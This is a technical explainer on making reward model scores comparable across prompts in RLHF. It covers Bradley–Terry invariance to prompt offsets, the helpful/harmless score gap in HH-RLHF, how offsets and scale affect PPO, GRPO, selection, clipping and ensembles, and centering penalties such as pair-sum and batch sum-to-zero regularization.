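# Centering, normalization and prior constraints for making reward model scores comparable across prompts

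## Why reward scores from different prompts are not comparable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers show an annotator two responses to the same prompt, record which one the annotator prefers, and fit a second model, called a reward model, to many thousands of these choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, or use the scores to pick good responses from a large collection.

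Every judgement in the training data compares two responses to the same prompt. But the scores are ordinary numbers, so it is easy to compare them across prompts, for example a recipe's score with that of a refusal to explain how to pick a lock. Several common procedures do this, sometimes without anyone intending it. Researchers have proposed corrections meant to make such comparisons meaningful. Evaluating these corrections requires knowing what pairwise training does and does not determine about a score.

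### The Bradley–Terry loss

The standard reward model is a pretrained language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This number is the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, the response y⁺ that the annotator chose, and the response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. The margin m is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

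To turn a margin into something trainable, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that statisticians have since used for taste tests and sports results. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to its score, dividing top and bottom by the strength of the chosen response gives

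P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) = σ(m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the training pairs:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of 0 means the model gives the chosen response a 50 percent chance of winning, and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 1 raises that chance to 73 percent and lowers the loss to 0.31. At a margin of −1, the model has the order wrong and the loss is 1.31. The usual measure of training success is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score.

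### What the loss leaves open

Now add an amount c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, with a different amount for each prompt if one likes. The margin becomes

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Adding the same amount c(x), called the prompt offset, to the score of every response to a prompt x leaves the loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking of those responses unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states this result as a proposition, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) give the same short proof in *Poolwise*. They also point out that the result is specific to training on comparisons. A model trained to predict numerical ratings is penalized whenever its average score for a prompt differs from the average rating, so ratings do determine the level of its scores.

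The gradients of the loss with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, so a small rise in the chosen score lowers the loss by as much as the same rise in the rejected score increases it. Training therefore drives the two scores apart but does not directly change their average. The constant term in the final linear layer of Lambert's example code cancels from every margin, so the Bradley–Terry loss alone does not change it from its initial value.

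Statisticians studied this problem long before reward models existed. If two football leagues never play each other, the results rank the teams within each league but don't show whether the champion of one would beat the bottom club of the other. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, consider the case where no chain of results connects two teams in either direction, and conclude that the fitted probability is arbitrary because there is "no basis for comparison". Most of the statistical literature rules this case out by assuming that comparisons link all the items, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) does throughout. Under that assumption, a single convention, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, fixes the level of all the scores.

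Preference data for language models break that assumption because each response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt, and often with just one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with the public arenas that rank chatbots. One such arena compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, N responses typically come with N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared only once.

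Reward modelling can work despite this sparsity because a single network computes all the scores from features of the text, rather than fitting each one separately, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and some smoothness assumptions, such a network recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. But their guarantee concerns score differences between the kinds of responses that annotators compared. If annotators only compared responses to the same prompt, the proof does not by itself rule out a constant that varies from prompt to prompt.

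They also suggest having annotators compare responses to different prompts, which would link the otherwise separate sets of scores. They show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how quality varies, annotators would label such pairs more reliably on average because the differences in quality would tend to be larger. However, the proof assumes that every response to every prompt has a true utility on one common scale, and it is not obvious that an annotator comparing a good recipe with a good refusal is measuring such a utility.

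### Offset and scale

The offset is the level of a prompt's scores, and the score scale is how far apart those scores are. Unlike the offset, the scale affects the loss. Doubling every score doubles all the margins, which changes the loss but not the pairwise accuracy.

In theory, the scale has a definite meaning. Under one set of assumptions, given by Sun and colleagues, each annotator perceives the true utility of a response plus a personal bias, and the difference between the biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. The margin is then the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks the better response. If three annotators in four prefer y⁺, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, about 1.1. If nine in ten do, it is lowest at log 9, about 2.2. Margins should therefore be wider for categories of prompts on which people agree more, and it would not be an error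 for a reward model to reproduce that difference.

When one response wins every comparison in a pair, no finite margin m is best, because the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) keeps falling as m grows and never reaches zero. Butler and Whelan credit the general condition to Ford (1957), who showed that finite estimates exist only if the teams cannot be split into two groups where one group won every game against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives a single requirement that rules out both missing comparisons and one-sided results. A dataset violates it if some group of items was never compared with the rest or was never preferred over the rest. Missing comparisons leave the offset undetermined, and when a group never wins, the scale goes to infinity.

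A typical preference dataset has both defects. With one label per pair, every pair is unanimous, and a model free to choose each score separately would push every margin up without limit. In practice the margins stay finite, partly because one set of weights has to fit many conflicting pairs, and partly because developers stop training early. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. The scale of a reward model's scores therefore depends on how much annotators agreed, how long the model was trained, and what mixture of data it was trained on.

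In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both. The models trained on both gave scores closer to zero than the specialised models did, even where they kept the correct preference. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as a loss of confidence, but some caution is needed because a score's distance from zero depends on both offset and scale, and only the margins between scores are relevant to confidence.

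Unrelated reward models score on very different scales. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias in reward models, reports a mean absolute score difference of 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another on its test of occupational bias. The study treats this gap as a difference in units and relies on measures that use only the sign of a score difference.

### Helpful and harmless scores in one reward model

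HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, is the clearest example of a difference in level. In its helpfulness part, annotators picked the more helpful of two responses. In its harmlessness part, they picked the more harmful of two, and the dataset lists the less harmful one as the chosen response. HH-RLHF remains a standard resource. As of October 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova counted over 28,000 monthly downloads and more than 501 public reward models trained on it.

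In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a baseline reward model on this dataset for one pass with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, to compare with their penalties that even out margins. They report the baseline's average scores for the chosen and rejected responses in each part of the dataset. The margins and midpoints below are calculated from those averages.

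| Part of HH-RLHF | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Margin | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −1.39 | −2.26 | 0.87 | −1.83 |
| Harmless | −4.15 | −5.23 | 1.08 | −4.69 |

In both the helpful and harmless parts, chosen responses score higher on average than rejected ones, by similar margins. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure, is also similar, at 74.4 percent on the helpful pairs and 73.2 percent on the harmless pairs. Yet the midpoints between the average chosen and rejected scores are about 2.9 apart, roughly three times the margin in either part. The average rejected helpful response, at −2.26, scores almost two points higher than the average chosen harmless response, at −4.15.

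Ouyang and colleagues call this "reward unfairness" and regard it as a defect. They worry that a language model trained to raise its score, or a filter that keeps the highest scores, may favour one type of data over another. They also found a similar separation between chat and safety prompts outside the training data, on the reward model benchmark RewardBench.

The rejected helpful response and the chosen harmless response answer different prompts, so the gap between their scores isn't necessarily a mistake. One might be a clumsy but usable packing list, the other a polite refusal to help someone stalk a former partner. No annotator compared the two, and it isn't clear what "better" would mean if one had. Adding 2.9 to the model's score for every response to a harmlessness prompt nearly closes the gap without changing the loss or either accuracy. Adding 10 instead puts the harmless responses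 far ahead, and the loss and accuracies still don't change. The preference data therefore don't favour any of the three models, the original or the two shifted versions, over the others.

Ouyang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They grant that a rejected response from one pair can reasonably outscore a chosen response from another pair when all four answer the same prompt, and that absolute scores from different domains are "generally incomparable". They still expect the score distributions to match, to avoid downstream problems. This requirement is defensible for some uses, but the preference data do not imply it.

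Why the harmless scores came out low rather than high is harder to explain. One plausible explanation is that the final layer multiplies the network's internal state by a fixed set of weights. The loss shapes those weights using only the difference between the two states in a pair, but the weights also multiply whatever the states have in common, which adds an offset to both scores. If evasive wording tends to lose in helpfulness pairs, training will give it a negative weight, and a prompt to which every sensible response is evasive may then get low scores for all of them. The offset would be a by-product of training, but it may still be meaningful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the scores of six released reward models lies between prompts, and some of that could reflect real differences in quality.

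### Measuring a category gap

A category gap is a difference in mean or spread between the score distributions of two categories of prompts. The simplest measure is the difference between the two mean scores. When each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, this equals the difference between the average midpoints, which is 2.9 in the HH-RLHF example.

The difference in means is hard to interpret on its own because it is in the units of one reward model. A gap of 2.9 would be negligible in a model with typical margins of 30 and overwhelming in one with typical margins of 0.01. Dividing by the typical margin removes the units. The average margin across the two parts of HH-RLHF is 0.98, so the gap is 2.9 margins, and it would still be 2.9 margins if all the scores were multiplied by a hundred. This figure is better for comparing reward models, or for comparing one model before and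 after a correction that also shrinks its scores. For example, a penalty that halved every score would halve the difference in means, but it would also halve the margins and leave the rankings unchanged.

For preference pairs, the variance of the scores in a category equals the variance of the midpoints plus a quarter of the mean squared margin. The standard deviation of a category's scores can therefore be large because its prompts sit at very different levels, or because the model strongly separates good responses from bad ones within each prompt. A correction suited to one of these will not necessarily help with the other. The ratio of the categories' average margins measures only the within-prompt part. In the HH-RLHF example it is 1.08 to 0.87, or 1.24, so the harmless pairs are spread about a quarter wider than the helpful ones, which is a small difference compared with the three-margin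 difference in level.

All of these measures depend on the responses being scored as well as on the reward model. If a stronger language model wrote the responses in one category, that category's mean score may rise even though the reward model hasn't changed. A comparison of two reward models therefore has to use the same responses for both.

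## When offset and scale differences affect the trained model

Whether a gap between helpful and harmless scores matters depends on how developers use the scores. Differences in scale affect the standard reinforcement learning objective, but prompt offsets do not. Both affect several other procedures.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀ for the policy before this stage of training. Developers rarely maximize the score alone, because the policy would drift towards odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate. They subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting policy. For one prompt, the objective is

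J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))].

Both averages run over responses drawn from π, and β sets how expensive it is to move. To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r(x, y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

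J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from this well-known result.

Adding an offset c(x) to every score for the prompt multiplies both Z(x) and each numerator by exp(c(x)/β). The factor cancels, so the best policy is the same whatever the size of the offset.

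The offset also doesn't affect trade-offs between categories of prompts, which can arise because a real policy is a single network and improving on one category can make it worse on another. The offset raises the objective, averaged over all prompts, by the average of c(x), which is the same for every policy. This assumes that the choice of prompts doesn't depend on the scores. A policy can't raise its average by answering recipe questions instead of questions about stalking, because it doesn't choose the questions.

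Scale is different. Under the best policy, the odds of response y₁ against response y₀ are

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₀|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₀|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))/β).

With β = 1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7, and a margin of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. If the two responses were equally likely at the start, the better one ends up with a probability of 73 percent for a margin of 1 and 88 percent for a margin of 2, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.11 and 0.33, respectively. Doubling a category's scale has the same effect as halving β for that category alone, so training optimizes that category harder. The effect grows quickly as β falls, and at β = 0.1 the same two margins multiply the odds by about 22,000 and 485 million.

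Optimizing one category harder can be justified. Developers may want the stronger push if the category's margins are wider because annotators agreed more, but it is hard to defend if the mixture of training data widened them. Even when the agreement is real, training can push too hard. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats a reference response 99 percent of the time with one that beats it 99.9 percent of the time. The margin between them is 2.3, so at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by ten. If the reference was already good, a reader would barely notice the difference, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model could detect it reliably.

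### Selection, thresholds and transformed scores

Developers also use reward models without reinforcement learning, as in best-of-n sampling, where they draw n responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Neither an offset nor a positive scale factor changes which response scores highest. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add that offsets also don't affect a comparison of two policies' average scores on the same prompts with the same reward model, since each prompt's offset enters both averages equally.

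Comparing policies by mean reward model score is not safe if the policies answer different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski assigned five language models to different mixes of prompts in twenty ways and ranked the models by mean score. The ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the twenty assignments, depending on the reward model. Offsets may not be the main cause, because subtracting the scores of reference responses didn't clearly improve the rankings.

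Pooled selection, which keeps the highest-scoring responses from a pool that spans many prompts, depends on offsets. Suppose four responses had the average scores from HH-RLHF, which are −1.39 (chosen) and −2.26 (rejected) for the helpful pair, and −4.15 (chosen) and −5.23 (rejected) for the harmless pair. Keeping the top half of this pool keeps both helpful responses and no harmless ones. Adding 2.87 to both harmless scores changes the selection to the two chosen responses, one from each category. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that removing prompt-level differences from real pools usually made the selected responses worse, even though the selection in this example looks better.

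A fixed threshold has the same problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human ratings. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half. On the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of six reward models. Some of that increase could reflect better responses, because the two datasets' responses came from different sources.

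Developers sometimes clip scores, replacing anything beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself, so that a few extreme values don't dominate training. With a lower limit of −4, the average chosen and rejected harmless responses would both score −4, leaving no margin between them, while the helpful scores would be unaffected. Without the 2.87 gap, the limit would have affected neither pair.

Clipping is a nonlinear transformation, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that all nonlinear transformations are sensitive to the offset. Another example is log σ(r), which rises almost in step with the score when the score is very negative and flattens out when it is high. Applied to the average helpful scores, it reduces the margin from 0.87 to 0.75. If a second reward model scored every helpful response 5 points higher, the margin after the transformation would be 0.04. Under the original KL-penalized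 objective, the two reward models lead to the same policy, because a difference in offset has no effect. After the transformation, the second gives almost no reason to improve, because the difference in offset has become a difference in scale, which does affect the objective.

Some developers train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that the errors of one won't carry through. If they take the mean, the models' offsets average into a single offset, which still cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. If they take the minimum, the offsets can change which response wins. Suppose model A scores two responses to a prompt 1 and 0, while model B scores them 0 and 3. The minimum for each response is 0, so they tie. If both of B's scores were 5 higher, both minimums would come from A and the first response would win. If they were 5 lower, both minimums would come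 from B and the second would win. Offsets can also change the result when developers take the median of three or more models. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier criticism that such offsets make statistics over a set of reward models meaningless, which is fair for the minimum and the median but too strong for the mean.

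Scale differences still matter when scores are averaged across models, because a model whose margins are ten times wider than another's will usually decide the ranking. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured this effect with two automatic reward signals, neither of them a preference model. When training combined the signals before normalizing them, one contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the other, and the trained model was less accurate.

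### Policy-gradient training in practice

The formula for π* describes the end point of perfect optimization, which real training approaches through many noisy steps. In a policy-gradient method, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an update changes the response's log-probability in proportion to the score. Developers usually first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical score for that prompt, to get the advantage. Subtracting a baseline or adding an offset doesn't change the average update if the amount depends only on the prompt, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and so can't all rise or fall together.

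But an offset does change individual updates. Suppose a policy gives two responses with equal probability, and a single parameter controls the odds between them. The better response scores 1 and the worse one 0. Without a baseline, the update is +0.5 when the policy samples the better response and 0 when it samples the worse one, for an average of +0.25. With an offset of 10, the updates become +5.5 and −5. The average is still +0.25, but half the updates go in the wrong direction. Their standard deviation is 21 times larger, so averaging the noise down to its earlier level takes 441 times as many samples. A baseline equal to the mean score, 10.5, removes the noise entirely, since both updates become +0.25.

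How much noise an offset adds therefore depends on how good the baseline is. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the default method for RLHF, trains a second network to predict the baseline. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove that PPO can make different updates for two reward models that differ only by prompt offsets if the baseline network starts from the same weights in both runs. The advantages would match only if the network's predictions already differed by exactly the offset. The offsets can therefore change the path of training, but they don't change the ideal optimum. The baseline network sees the prompt, so it can learn the offset over time. Some developers, including Wang, Shi and colleagues, initialize it from the reward model to give it a head start.

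Two other methods cancel the offset, so it has no effect on a single update. Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses only the score difference between two responses to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses per prompt and subtracts their mean score from each response's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this baseline as local to the prompt.

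The textbook also describes a common trick that can bring the gap back. Developers often standardize a batch by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, to keep updates at a reasonable size. Consider a batch with equal numbers of helpful and harmless prompts, whose category means are 2.87 apart, as in HH-RLHF. Let the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt be 0.5, which is about what a margin of 1 between two responses gives. Each category mean is 1.435 from the batch mean, so the total standard deviation is

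√(0.5² + 1.435²) ≈ 1.52.

The gap raises the divisor from 0.5 to 1.52, so the within-prompt differences end up with a standard deviation of 0.5/1.52, or about 0.33, instead of 1. This removes two thirds of the useful signal, and if developers apply the KL penalty separately, it has the same effect as tripling β. The reduction is equal for both categories, so it weakens training without favouring either. Developers can avoid it by subtracting a good baseline for each prompt before standardizing, which removes the category gap from the batch and returns the divisor to 0.5.

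None of these baselines removes a difference in scale. Doubling the scores for a prompt doubles the advantages and therefore the updates. *GoLongRL* (2026), which trains models on several kinds of long-document task, derives a bound on the gradient from each prompt and finds that the main factor is the variance of that prompt's scores. Scale can also affect which prompts are used in training. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a scheduler that picks prompts by the size of their learning signal, and warns that tasks on larger scales can crowd out the rest unless developers normalize the signal first. Such a scheduler also breaks the assumption in the derivation above that the choice of prompts doesn't depend on the scores.

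Standard GRPO also removes scale differences, by dividing each prompt's advantages by their standard deviation, but this gives a prompt whose responses are nearly tied as much influence as one with a clear winner. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that this amplifies noise, and reports that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity with a Bradley–Terry style reward model. On reasoning tasks, however, *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between normalizing per prompt, per minibatch and not at all. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) predicts from theory that normalizing per prompt helps when the prompts differ a lot, but helps little once only a few similar prompts remain active.

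### Does a category gap favour helpfulness over harmlessness?

Ouyang and colleagues claim that if developers use scores with a gap like the one in HH-RLHF for rejection sampling or reinforcement learning, the trained model "becomes more helpful but neglects harmlessness". This is right for rejection sampling, which trains the model on the highest-scoring samples, if the selection pools responses across prompts, because the harmless examples then mostly drop out of the training data. If developers instead keep the best response to each prompt, the gap has no effect.

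The claim doesn't follow for reinforcement learning. If the gap is a pure offset, the KL-penalized objective has the same optimum with or without it. The difference in scale would have the opposite effect from the one claimed, because the margins in HH-RLHF are slightly wider on the harmless pairs. If the policy's own responses have similar margins, then at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.9 on harmless prompts and by 2.4 on helpful ones. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues recount that when Anthropic's researchers trained a single reward model on both kinds of data in 2022, the policy over-optimized harmlessness, so the researchers raised the share of helpfulness data. This is consistent with an effect of scale, but nobody has shown that scale was the cause.

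Clipping could still produce the effect that Ouyang and colleagues describe, if the lower limit sets the scores on harmless prompts to the same value but leaves those on helpful prompts unchanged. A poor baseline early in PPO training could also produce it. If scores were low on every harmless prompt, the first updates would make the policy's responses to those prompts less likely, whether they were good or bad. These changes cancel on average, but may not cancel exactly because PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy. It isn't obvious which category would suffer, and the effect should fade as the baseline network learns.

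The most serious possibility is that the gap isn't a pure offset but comes partly from the possible penalty on evasive wording described earlier. Consider a borderline question, such as how to dispose of old medication. If evasive answers lose points for their wording and direct answers don't, the policy will learn to be more direct, because the difference is between two responses to the same prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue that reward models learn biases of this kind, tied to the format of a response. In one of their examples, a prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scores a tech article (−3.01) slightly above an advertisement (−3.15). Adding a constant to a whole category can't fix an error like this, since it leaves the two responses in the same order. On harmful requests, though, the harmlessness pairs train the reward model to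 score safer responses higher, which should limit the damage.

None of the experiments in these papers isolates the effect of a category gap on reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues tested their corrections on reward models and on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Wu and colleagues prove that prompt offsets don't affect DPO, so removing an offset can't explain any improvement in those runs. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred their offset-free algorithm's responses over PPO's in 57 percent of comparisons, but the two algorithms differ in much more than their treatment of offsets. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran PPO with an explicit reward model, but they also retrained the reward model, and they tested the resulting policies on knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and conversation,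 not harmlessness.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that centering alone didn't change the results of PPO. This is the closest test of a pure offset, but it covered only the helpfulness task. For data selection, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two policies with DPO, one on data filtered by raw scores and the other on data filtered by reference-centered scores. The filters kept quite different data, yet neither policy clearly won when two judge models compared them. This is weak evidence that the offset was harmless, because each policy beat the model before DPO training in only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons, so there was little improvement for either filter to affect.

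One could test this directly by training two policies on the same mix of helpful and harmless prompts, with the same reward model and random seed, and adding a constant to every score on the harmless prompts in one run. With a prompt-local baseline and no clipping, the two policies should be identical up to rounding error. With PPO, the difference between them would measure how much the offset matters in practice.

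## Training penalties that pull scores toward zero

The most direct way to set the level of a reward model's scores is to add a centering penalty to the training loss. Among models that differ only in their prompt offsets, the penalty favours those with scores near zero. One version pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero, and another does the same to the average score of a training batch. Only the first does much to reduce differences in offset between prompts.

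### The pair-sum penalty

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied whether a group of reward models is harder to exploit than a single one. For each task and model size they trained 25 reward models, starting from five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuning each copy five times. They then combined the scores of five models at a time, using the median or the minimum among other methods. Because prompt offsets can change these results, they added a penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair. Written as a loss to be minimized, their objective is

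loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and η is a small positive number. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign on a likelihood to be maximized, which would favour large sums, but the accompanying text makes clear that the aim is to bring the sums towards zero.

Rewriting the two scores as a midpoint s and a margin m shows what the penalty does. The sum of the scores is 2s, so

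loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + 4ηs².

The first term depends only on the margin, and the second, the penalty, depends only on the midpoint. Subtracting the midpoint from both scores in a pair reduces the penalty to zero without changing the margin. If each prompt has one pair and the model is flexible enough to shift each prompt's scores separately, it can therefore reduce the whole penalty to zero for any positive η without changing any margin.

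If every pair in the HH-RLHF example had a midpoint of zero and the margins stayed the same, the average chosen and rejected scores would be 0.44 and −0.44 for helpful pairs, and 0.54 and −0.54 for harmless pairs. Both groups would then have the same mean score but still differ in scale. Two excellent responses to one prompt would also have the same average score as two poor responses to another. A later section discusses this loss of information.

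Centering each model's scores at zero also resolves the earlier example, in which model A scored two responses 1 and 0 while model B scored them 0 and 3. A's scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and B's become −1.5 and 1.5. The lower score is −1.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second, so the second ranks higher regardless of B's original offset.

A real reward model can't shift each prompt's scores separately, because one set of weights produces them all, so the size of η matters. The Bradley–Terry loss has a gradient of magnitude σ(−m) on each score, where m is the margin. This is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and never exceeds 1. The penalty's gradient has magnitude 4η|s|, where s is the pair's midpoint, and moves both scores in the same direction. Harmless pairs in HH-RLHF have an average midpoint of −4.69, which gives 0.19 at η = 0.01 and 1.88 at η = 0.1. At η = 0.1, training therefore prioritizes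 shifting both scores over separating them until the midpoint is much closer to zero.

### Three or more responses to a prompt

The clean separation between midpoint and margin breaks down when a response appears in several pairs. Suppose that a prompt has K responses with scores r₁ to r_K, and that the training data contain every possible pair. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so the squared terms add up to (K − 1)Σr². The cross terms add up to (Σr)² − Σr². Together they give

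sum of (rᵢ + rⱼ)² over all pairs = (K − 2)Σr² + (Σr)².

With two responses, the first term is zero, leaving the squared sum from before. With three or more, the penalty is zero only if every score is zero, in which case the model doesn't distinguish between the responses. Scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 already have a mean of zero, but the penalty on their six pairs totals 40η. Halving the scores would cut it to 10η.

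Let μ be the mean of the K scores and v their variance. The average penalty per pair is then

η[4μ² + 2v(K − 2)/(K − 1)].

The penalty on the mean is the same for any K, but the penalty on the variance rises from zero at K = 2 to ηv at K = 3 and approaches 2ηv for large K. Penalizing only μ² would fix the level of the scores without shrinking their spread.

Shrinking scores isn't always harmful. When all annotators agree, the Bradley–Terry loss alone has no finite optimum, and adding the pair-sum penalty doesn't change that for a single pair. But with three responses in an undisputed order, the penalized loss at η = 0.01 is lowest when neighbouring responses are about 2.9 apart, giving a predicted 95 percent chance that the better one wins. At η = 0.1, the best margin falls to about 1.35, or 79 percent. Both settings preserve the order of the responses.

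The penalty can also make scores harder to compare across categories. If a developer combines helpfulness data that have four ranked responses per prompt with harmlessness data that have two, the penalty compresses the helpfulness scores but not the harmlessness scores. This brings the category means closer together, but their score scales may differ more.

### Zero totals over a batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a penalty with a similar name and a different effect, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR). For a batch of B preference pairs, it adds

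λ · (mean of all 2B scores in the batch)²

to the Bradley–Terry loss. The two scores in a pair average to its midpoint, so the penalty depends on the mean of the midpoints and not on any margin. It also doesn't depend on how the individual midpoints are arranged around their mean.

In a batch with equal numbers of helpful and harmless pairs from HH-RLHF, the mean score is −3.26, and adding 3.26 to every score the model gives brings the penalty to zero. The midpoints are then about +1.43 for helpful pairs and −1.43 for harmless ones, still 2.9 apart. Because one constant for the whole model satisfies the penalty, the penalty doesn't fix the offsets of individual prompts or categories.

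Random batches add a slight pull on the individual midpoints because the batch mean varies with the mix of prompts. If V is the variance of the midpoints, the expected penalty is λ(μ² + V/B), where μ is now the mean over the whole dataset. For the pair-sum penalty, it is 4η(μ² + V). Hong and colleagues trained on batches of 128 pairs, mostly with λ = 0.001. If they computed the mean over the full batch, their penalty on V is about 5,000 times weaker than a pair-sum penalty with η = 0.01. Building each batch from a single category would pull every category's mean toward zero, but they did not test that method.

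Hong and colleagues wanted the penalty to prevent over-optimization, not to make scores comparable across prompts. By over-optimization they mean that a reward model gets better on data like its training set while stagnating or getting worse on other data. They trace this to the network's internal state at the end of the text. During ordinary training, the differences between the states for chosen and rejected responses grow and become more uneven. They argue that the penalty counteracts this by restraining extreme scores.

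The formula doesn't support that explanation as it stands. The paper gives a gradient that pulls on each response in proportion to its own score, but differentiating the penalty gives a pull proportional to the batch mean, which is the same for every response in the batch. A response that scores 10 in a batch with a mean of zero therefore gets no pull. The paper's gradient belongs to a different penalty, on the average squared score, which would restrain outliers and also shrink the spread. The paper does report a narrower range of internal-state lengths in the models trained with BSR, so the method has some effect, but the reason is unclear.

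### Accuracy with and without a penalty

Hong and colleagues provide the most careful comparison for the batch penalty. They trained reward models on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from 17 language models, and used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. One test used other responses to the training prompts. A harder one used new prompts and responses from four new language models. They report results on the harder test as Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table converts τ to pairwise accuracy, in percent.

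| Reward model | Training prompts, plain loss | Training prompts, with BSR | New prompts and writers, plain loss | New prompts and writers, with BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 81.3 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 84.2 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 84.8 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.0 | 85.4 | 79.4 | 80.5 |

The penalty does not noticeably reduce performance on familiar prompts and improves it by up to about one point on unfamiliar ones. The gains are larger for the 3B models.

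RM-Bench, a public benchmark, includes hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more attractive style, and easy pairs, in which the better response does. As the penalty weight λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.9 to 55.7 percent on hard pairs and fell from 87.4 to 81.9 percent on easy pairs. Overall accuracy stayed between 69.9 and 70.2 percent. The model without a penalty scored 70.1 percent overall, but it was a checkpoint released by another team, so differences from it may have other causes. The trend across the three penalized models is better evidence, and it suggests that a stronger penalty made the reward model rely less on style. Adding a constant to all scores could not have had this effect.

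Hong and colleagues also trained policies with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that uses the average score of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. As in GRPO, prompt offsets cancel, so any benefit must come from changes in the margins. With the Qwen2.5 3B reward models, the policy trained on BSR scores kept improving according to the reward model that had labelled the data, while the policy trained on plain scores stopped improving in the second half of training. In a larger experiment, where the comparison model was again the other team's checkpoint, BSR cut the average response length from 2,180 to 1,337 and raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, from 8.41 to 9.02 percent.

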